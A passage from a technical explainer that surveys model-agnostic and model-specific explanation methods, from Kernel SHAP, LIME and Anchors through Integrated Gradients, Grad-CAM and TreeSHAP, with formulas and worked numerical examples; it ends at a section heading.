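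The formula divides by zero for the full row and the empty row, so their weight is infinite. In practice, the linear model must match the prediction and the baseline output exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all rows then returns the Shapley values. While preparing the paper, they found that economists had published an equivalent formulation in 1988.

In the example, the intercept must therefore be 0 and the two slopes must add up to 6. The other two rows, with outputs 2 and 0, have equal weights. Under this restriction, slopes of 4 and 2 fit those outputs best. The table compares these slopes with the result of removing one feature at a time and with two fits without the restriction.

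| Calculation | a | b | Intercept | Sum at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 6 | 4 | none | 10 |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Linear fit, all four points equal | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Linear fit, points near (1, 1) favoured | 4.67 | 2.67 | −1.78 | 5.56 |

The unweighted fit is the best straight-line summary of the model over the four on/off points. No straight line passes through all of them, and this one misses each by 1. Its slopes match the Shapley values only because there are two features. Suppose a model instead multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is all zeros. Each Shapley value is then 1/3, but each slope is 1/4.

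The last row of the table most resembles LIME. It gives the point (1, 1) a weight of 1, the points with one feature missing a weight of 1/2 each, and the point (0, 0) a weight of 1/4. Feature a adds 6 when b is present and 2 when b is absent, and these weights count the first case twice as much, so the slope for a is (6 + 6 + 2) / 3, or 4.67. The same calculation for b gives (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or 2.67. These slopes describe how the model responds around the actual input, where the other feature is usually present. They don't divide up the prediction, and with the intercept included they add up to 5.56 instead of the model's output of 6.

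### Anchors: a rule that holds the prediction in place

A list of weights does not tell the reader which other inputs it applies to. In the sentence "This is not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction, and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "This is not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with an if-then rule. A rule A that is true of the input x is an anchor if

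P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered version of x. They set τ at 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that "not" and "bad" both appear. As long as those two words stay, the prediction remains positive at least 95% of the time, whatever random words replace the others.

This probability is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of altered inputs to which it applies. Among rules that are precise enough, the method searches for the one with the largest coverage. On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the model's prediction also depended on the size of the loan, and one anchor for a good loan combined a score in that range with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

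How the method alters an input depends on the kind of data. In a text, it replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring words similar to the originals. In a table, it keeps the features in the rule and draws the rest of the row from real data. In an image, it keeps the patches in the rule and lays a different photograph over the rest.

The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms each candidate rule by adding one condition that is true of the input being explained. It estimates a candidate's precision by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy the rule. To limit the number of runs, it concentrates on the most promising candidates, using an algorithm designed to find the best of several slot machines. The algorithm repeatedly tests the leading candidate and its strongest rival on more altered inputs, and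 stops when the leader's lowest plausible precision is no more than 0.1 below the rival's highest.

After each round, the search keeps the ten best candidates and tries to extend them. It accepts a rule once the precision exceeds τ with 95% confidence. The search always ends because a rule that lists every feature of the input is certain to meet this threshold, though it applies to almost no other inputs. Anchors tend to be long when the input is near the model's decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions.

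### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that matters

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They took the notion of the closest possible world from philosophy, where David Lewis had used it in 1973 to analyse counterfactual statements.

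To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, their method minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term pulls the search towards the wanted output and the second holds it near the original. The method solves this repeatedly with a larger λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, partly to avoid getting stuck and partly because different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, all of which may interest the person.

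The recommended distance adds up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Half of all cases lie within one median absolute deviation of the median. Suppose this deviation is £8,000 for income and three years for job tenure among applicants at Ana's bank. Raising Ana's income by £4,000 then adds 0.5 to the distance, and three more years in her job add 1. Because the formula sums absolute changes, it favours counterfactuals that alter few features.

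Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how the choice of distance affects a counterfactual. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a prediction below the mean. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual for reaching the mean was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even a huge change in grade average counted as small. With the recommended distance, the counterfactual was an exam score of 34.9 and no change in the grade average.

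The search also produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with race fixed at each value and kept the closer result. For the two Black students among their examples, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white and raised the exam score, which shows that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not prove that the predictions were independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

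The counterfactual method treats features as independent, so it may recommend a higher income without accounting for the applicant's need to change jobs first. Wachter and colleagues defended this simplicity on the grounds that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain to lay people.

The idea is model-agnostic, but the paper optimises with Adam, which normally uses gradients. An analyst who can only query the model has to estimate the gradients or try candidate changes directly.

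### Permutation importance

Breiman's shuffling measure of 2001 belonged to random forests, but nothing in the idea requires a forest. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, restated it for any model under the name model reliance:

reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled / expected loss with the original data

The loss can be any measure of error. Scrambling, like Breiman's shuffling, keeps the feature's overall distribution but removes its information about the outcome. If a model's average squared error rises from 4 to 10 when an analyst shuffles the debt column, its reliance on debt is 10 / 4, or 2.5. A value of 1 means no reliance. The value can fall below 1 if, for example, a model's predictions rise with a feature that actually lowers the outcome.

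The analyst does not retrain the model after scrambling, so the score describes what this model uses. Another model that predicts equally well might use different features. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a range instead of one number. They collect all models of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends this to all features at once, treating each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature.

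### Effect plots

An importance score does not show whether more debt raises or lowers the prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls the direction of this change a feature effect, which is usually shown as a curve.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the oldest of these curves, the partial dependence plot, together with gradient boosting, a way of building a model from many small trees. For a value x of the chosen feature, the height of the curve is

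PD(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(x, other features of case i)

To draw a partial dependence plot for debt, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to zero, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the model on all the applicants and averages the predictions. The analyst then repeats this for higher debts.

Partial dependence plots show averages, so they can hide opposite effects. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rose with a feature x₂ for about half the cases and fell at the same rate for the others, depending on a third feature. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on these data was almost flat, as if x₂ had no effect.

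Goldstein and colleagues' remedy, individual conditional expectation, draws a separate curve for each case instead of averaging them. In the simulation, the plot showed one group of rising lines and another of falling lines. If the chosen feature does not interact with any other, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. They also shift the curves to start from the same point, which makes differences in shape easier to see.

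A second difficulty arises when features are correlated. Setting every applicant's debt to a very high figure creates combinations, such as huge debts with a tiny income, that the model never saw in training. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid them. The procedure divides the feature's range into intervals. Within each interval it takes only the cases that fall there, moves each one from the lower end to the upper end, and averages the changes in the prediction. The height of the curve at x is the sum of these average changes up to x:

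ALE(x) = Σ average [ f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features) ] − constant

The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

Suppose a model computes 2a + 4ab, where a and b vary evenly between 0 and 1 and are equal in every recorded case. The partial dependence of a is 4a, but computing it means running the model on pairs such as a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, which never occur. Averaging the predictions for cases near each value of a avoids such pairs but gives 2a + 4a², which rises from 0 to 6 and attributes b's entire effect to a. Accumulated local effects add up the model's slope with respect to a, which is 2 + 4b and so equals 2 + 4a in these data. Ignoring the constant, the resulting curve is 2a + 2a², which rises from 0 to 4. The curve for b is 2b², which accounts for the remaining 2 of the total rise of 6.

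Apley also defined a version for pairs of features and warned against interpreting the single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies the method, with 20 intervals per feature, to a model of survival times, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) develops importance scores from it.

Permutation importance, partial dependence and individual conditional expectation all predate 2015. The later surge in research brought them into general use alongside newer methods, and by 2020 *Interpretable Machine Learning* listed all three as popular. Accumulated local effects were developed during that surge.

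### Running cost

Running the model accounts for nearly all the computation in these methods. In the table, M is the number of features, n the number of cases in the data and K the number of values at which the analyst computes a curve.

| Method | Runs of the model | Explains |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | one per altered copy | one prediction |
| Exact Shapley values | at least 2^M | one prediction |
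| Kernel SHAP | at least one per sampled row | one prediction |
| Anchors | varies with the difficulty of the search | one prediction |
| Counterfactual explanation | at least one per optimisation step, for every start | one prediction |
| Permutation importance | n per shuffle | one feature, whole data set |
| Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation | K × n | one feature, whole data set |
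| Accumulated local effects | 2 × n | one feature, whole data set |

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. If the value function averages over 100 background cases, each subset takes 100 runs of the model. Analysts can sample random orders of the features instead, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than this older sampling method for similar accuracy, but they still used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits.

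The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model. With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from Inception, a large image network. Each anchor in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to find.

On Apley's census data, which cover 30,162 people, a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes about 1.5 million model runs, while accumulated local effects take about 60,000, however many intervals the analyst chooses. For a pair of features on a 50-by-50 grid, partial dependence needs 625 times as many runs as accumulated local effects.

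## How model-specific methods work

Most model-specific methods for neural networks pass a signal backwards from the output towards the input, while TreeSHAP follows the branches of decision trees.

### The gradient and its two weaknesses

An image network computes a score for each class, such as "gazelle". The gradient gives how fast that score changes with each pixel value. Baehrens and colleagues had already explained other classifiers with gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network trained on ImageNet. If the score S were a linear function of the image I, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ it is approximately so:

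S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the size of w at each pixel. In a colour image, w has three values at each pixel, and the map uses the largest of their sizes.

Software computes w by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. A signal of 1 starts at the class score and travels back through the layers, multiplied at each step by that step's slope. Most image networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so it blocks the signal when z is negative. One backward pass produces the whole map, however many pixels the image has.

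Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, starting from the most salient pixels and using colour to find the rest of each object. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%. The winning system's error was 29.9%, but it had learned from images with the objects' positions marked.

The first of two complaints that followed was that gradient maps were noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe maps that pick out scattered pixels with no obvious connection to the object. When they changed a photograph by amounts too small to see, the network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked fluctuated sharply. They concede that the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

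The second complaint about gradients was saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the entire output.

Even without noise or saturation, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. But the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. The method known as gradient × input recovers these contributions by multiplying each input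 by its gradient.

When features interact, gradient × input scores no longer add up to the prediction. For f(a, b) = 2a + 4ab, the gradient is (2 + 4b, 4a), which is (6, 4) at (1, 1). Both inputs are 1, so the scores are also 6 and 4. They add up to 10 instead of 6 because both include the interaction term, 4ab. Removing one feature at a time also counts the interaction twice.

### Dropping negative signals on the way back

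Two methods produce cleaner pictures by changing how the backward pass handles ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the earlier one, deconvolution, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It runs a network's layers in reverse to reconstruct the part of an image that activated a particular unit. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches backpropagation except at the ReLUs, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks negative signals whether or not the unit was on.

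Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), applies both rules. If R is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above and z is the unit's input, the signal passed down is

Backpropagation: R if z > 0, otherwise 0

Deconvolution: R if R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Signal from above | Unit in the forward pass | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
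|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | on | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| +3 | off | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| −2 | on | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because their network had no max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. Deconvolution relies on a record of where those values were. Without that record, deconvolution failed on the higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient.

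Both methods discard negative signals, which mark units that lower the score, so they lose evidence against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). If x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output steadily from 2 to 0. But both methods give x₂ an importance score of zero for every input, because the signal that reaches its ReLU is never positive.

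Guided backpropagation doesn't solve saturation either, since units that are off still block the signal. RectGrad, a later variant described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, passes the signal only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

### Sharing out the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the prediction f(x) as a quantity of relevance. They share it among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer, until it reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same throughout:

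f(x) = … = Σ R in layer l + 1 = Σ R in layer l = … = Σ R over the pixels

Bach and colleagues define the method by this constraint and allow different rules for meeting it. The constraint does not guarantee a sensible explanation. One rule they give satisfies it but assigns every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could count against the class.

Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to it:

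R(i ← k) = R(k) · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of lower unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k, and the sum covers all units that feed k. If two units contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. But if they contribute 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, so they receive 60 and −58.

The ε-rule prevents such extreme values by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1 the two units receive 30 and −29. These add up to 1, so the rule has lost half the relevance. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule in the final fully connected layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

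Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just A Black Box* that the basic rule reduces to gradient × input in a ReLU network, provided the denominators include the bias, the constant that each unit adds to its inputs. A unit's activation then appears in the numerator when the unit receives relevance from above and in the denominator when it passes relevance down, so the two cancel at every layer. This leaves the input multiplied by a sum over all active paths to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. That sum is the gradient.

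In such networks, the basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation as the gradient. The biases also absorb part of the relevance, so the pixel scores may not add up to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε-rule is equivalent to replacing each unit's slope with its output divided by its input. Because a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, this ratio becomes very large for inputs near 0, and they found that the resulting attributions were not meaningful.

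DeepLIFT compares the network's behaviour on the input with its behaviour on a reference input, another name for a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run both through the network, record how much each unit's activation changes, and share out the change in the output. At a ReLU, their Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of changes:

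m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

In the saturated example, as x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the ReLU's change in output to its change in input is ½, whereas its slope at x = 2 is 0. With the ratio in place of the slope, x receives the whole output of 1.

The same rule removes jumps at thresholds. A unit that computes max(0, x − 10) outputs a value just above 0 when x is slightly above 10. Gradient × input gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10 but a score just over 10 when x is slightly above it. DeepLIFT gives x a score equal to the unit's output.

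The Rescale rule can still give no credit to a feature that matters. Suppose a network computes the smaller of x₁ and x₂ as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs 3 and 1 and a reference of zero. The rule gives x₂ the full output of 1 and x₁ nothing, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which computes Shapley values for the positive and negative parts of a unit's input. In this example, RevealCancel gives each input ½. However, it can also credit noise that a unit has filtered out. In their model of DNA sequences, they got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

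Features that are multiplied together need a separate rule. In the 2016 preprint, each factor's contribution is its change from the reference times the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. For 2a + 4ab, this splits the interaction equally, giving 4 to a and 2 to b. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT loses completeness if it uses ordinary slopes for products instead. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, it gives each feature 1, so the contributions sum to 2 although the output is 1. Such products occur in the gates of recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time.

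A feature's score also depends on the choice of output. Suppose a network adds two features and converts the sum to a probability with a sigmoid. If one feature is 100 and the other 0, the first receives 0.5, the full rise from the reference probability. If both are 100, each receives only 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the sum. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sigmoid's input instead of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues also used raw class scores when they generated an image typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall.

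### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, every feature moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. The integral is the feature's average gradient along that line. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 attributes the full output of 1 to x.

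For the function 2a + 4ab with a baseline of (0, 0), a and b both equal α along the path, so the gradient is (2 + 4α, 4α). Its average is (4, 2), and these two values add up to 6, as completeness requires.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over steps. With the paper's formula, ten steps give 4.2 and 2.2, which total 6.4, and a hundred steps give a total of 6.04. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with the actual change in output and to add steps if the two differ. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the error within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

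"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) derives integrated gradients from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. Gradients fail this requirement in saturated regions, where the slope is zero. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same scores, however they are built. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation fail this requirement because they multiply ratios of finite changes from layer to layer, and the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general, as it does for gradients.

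Paths other than a straight line can also satisfy both axioms. In the example, raising a first and then b assigns 2 to a and 4 to b, whereas the opposite order assigns 6 to a and 0 to b. All such paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

Averaging over all the paths that switch on one feature at a time gives the Shapley value, which for this model is also (4, 2). The two methods can disagree for a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full output of 1, because x₁ is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. Economists already knew both as ways of sharing the cost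 of a joint project, and they call the straight-line version the Aumann–Shapley method, after a 1974 book.

Users must also choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero word vectors. A near-zero score alone is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but the attributions could then reflect the alteration. A black baseline has the drawback that black pixels receive an attribution of zero, because they don't change along the path. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for gradient × input, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black has the value 0.

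Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours in one network that predicted the activity of molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation is uncommon in images of handwritten digits, because Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input when they erased the pixels that each method rated most important.

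### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with the noise. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances, its average in a small neighbourhood is more informative than its value at one point. They add random noise to the image n times, compute the saliency map M for each copy and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

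The noise level σ controls the size of the neighbourhood. For a network trained on ImageNet, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave maps that looked sharp but kept the structure of the image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The procedure works with any gradient-based map, and Smilkov and colleagues also combined it with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They judged the results by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the maps for two objects in one photograph differed.

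Averaging gradients over nearby points does little to fix saturation. In the saturated example at x = 2, noise with a σ of 0.4 rarely moves x below 1, so the average slope is only 0.006. For 2a + 4ab, the upward and downward deviations cancel, so SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, (6, 4).

Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If a pixel is already at maximum brightness, half of the noisy copies make it brighter still. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples. Other variants add noise to the network's weights. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both.

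Part of a map's appearance depends on how software draws it. A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the others, and the map may look almost entirely black unless the software caps them. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. They also found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign. Multiplying the gradients by the input sharpens a map too, but the sharp edges may come from the photograph rather than the gradients.

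### How the formulas are related

Ancona and colleagues wrote several of these methods in a common form. Each method multiplies an input, or its difference from a baseline, by a gradient. The methods differ in what they use as the slope of each nonlinear unit. Gradient × input uses the true slope, the ε-rule uses output divided by input, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of changes from the baseline. This makes the methods easy to program, because a developer only has to replace the slope in ordinary backpropagation.

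The ε-rule equals gradient × input if every nonlinear unit is a ReLU, ignoring the small ε. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear units output 0 for an input of 0. In a linear model, gradient × input, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions. DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients because it takes one step instead of many, and Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates Integrated Gradients well except in networks that multiply features.

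| Method | Score of feature i | Result for 2a + 4ab at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 6, 4 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | 6, 4 | 10 |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over noisy copies | 6, 4 | 10 |
| DeepLIFT with the product rule | change in xᵢ × multiplier | 4, 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | change in xᵢ × average gradient on the path | 4, 2 | 6 |

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

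Pixel-level heatmaps often fail to distinguish between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation gives nearly the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog". Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM avoid this by building their heatmaps from a deep layer of the network, where each unit responds to a region of the image.

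A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The last convolutional layer still records where each pattern occurs, but the fully connected layers after it lose that information. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore regard the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail.

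Class activation mapping (CAM) requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. CAM multiplies the unaveraged maps by the same weights and adds them up to make a heatmap. Networks with other designs need rebuilding and retraining before CAM can explain them. For the VGG-16 network, this raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

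Grad-CAM obtains the weights from gradients and leaves the network as it is. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, y the class score and Z the number of cells in a map, then

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU( Σ αₖAᵏ )

The first line averages the gradient over all cells of a map, which gives the map's weight for that class. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose the last layer has two maps. The first has an activation of 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and the second has an activation of 5 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −0.2. The heatmap then shows 2 at the top left. The total at the bottom right is −1, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because those regions probably belong to other classes. They found that heatmaps located objects less well when negative totals were kept.

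In a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM's gradients are proportional to CAM's weights, so the two methods give the same pattern before the ReLU. But Grad-CAM needs only an output with a gradient, such as a class score, a word in a caption, or the answer to a question about a picture.

The heatmap is coarse because it has only as many cells as each feature map. In VGG-16, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells, or one cell for every 16-by-16 block of pixels. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the photograph produces smooth blobs without adding detail. Earlier layers have finer maps, but Grad-CAM distinguishes classes less well when it uses them. Averaging the gradients also loses detail, because each map gets a single weight even if its pattern counts for the class in one place and against it in another.

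A heatmap may therefore show that the network used the cat without showing why it predicted "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, which restores details such as stripes and pointed ears. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that Guided Grad-CAM also inherits guided backpropagation's inability to show negative evidence.

### TreeSHAP

Decision trees have no useful gradient, because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. In 2018, Lundberg, Lee and Gabriel Erion introduced TreeSHAP, which instead uses a tree's structure to compute Shapley values without going through every subset of features.

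A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where the leaf the case reaches contributes its value and every other leaf contributes 0. The Shapley values of a sum equal the sum of the Shapley values of its terms, so the algorithm can treat each leaf as a small game whose only players are the features on the path to that leaf.

If a and b can only be 0 or 1, a tree with three leaves can compute 2a + 4ab. It returns 0 if a = 0, 2 if a = 1 and b = 0, and 6 if both are 1. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Each feature's contribution is its average effect over the two orders in which the features can change from 0 to 1. The first leaf has a value of 0 and contributes nothing. The second leaf applies only when a = 1 and b = 0. If a changes first, it adds 2 and b then subtracts 2. If b changes first, neither has an effect. On average, a receives 1 and b receives −1. The third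 leaf requires both features to be 1, so whichever changes last adds 6, and each receives 3 on average. The totals are 4 for a and 2 for b.

This calculation uses a single baseline. The interventional version of TreeSHAP repeats it with each background case as the baseline, then averages the results. The original, path-dependent version instead weights each branch by its share of training records.

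A path with 20 different features still has about a million subsets. TreeSHAP avoids listing them because the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features a subset contains. For each feature j on the path, let rⱼ be the share of training records that follow the path at that feature's split, and let sⱼ be 1 if the case being explained follows it and 0 if not. Multiplying out

(r₁ + s₁z)(r₂ + s₂z)(r₃ + s₃z) …

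collects the subsets by size. The number in front of z², for example, is the total over all subsets with two known features. A path with 20 features thus needs 21 totals instead of a million separate terms.

If D is the greatest depth of a tree, multiplying out the brackets takes on the order of D² steps. To find one feature's contribution, the algorithm divides out that feature's bracket, which takes about D steps, and doing so for every feature on the path takes D² again. For T trees with up to L leaves each and M features in total, the running time falls

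from O(T · L · 2ᴹ) to O(T · L · D²)

where O(…) means that the time grows at most in proportion to the expression. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 1,024 leaves each and 50 features, the first expression is about 10²¹ and the second about 10⁸. The result is exact for the value function in use.

### Attention weights and concept activation vectors

Attention weights, whose faithfulness as explanations researchers dispute, come from a score eᵢ that the network gives each word i of a text. The network turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

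weightᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

An attention layer gives each word a weight and passes the weighted average of the words' internal vectors to the next step of the network. Reading these weights as importance takes no extra computation, but they describe only one route through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

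Concept activation vectors address a limit of heatmaps, which show where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was. A heatmap over a zebra doesn't reveal whether the network used the stripes or the shape. Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018 that users define a concept by supplying examples, such as pictures of striped things, along with a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept's vector v is the direction in which activations become more like those of the striped pictures. For an image with activations h at that layer, the sensitivity of the class score y to the concept is

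sensitivity = ∇y(h) · v

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The concept's global score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive value. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random sets and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from those of random vectors.

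A concept need not occupy a particular part of an image. Given suitable examples, a user could test whether a sepia tint affects the label "retro", an effect that a list of image patches cannot show. However, the method tests only concepts that the user thinks of, and it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each one without dividing the prediction among them.

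## What proofs show about LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

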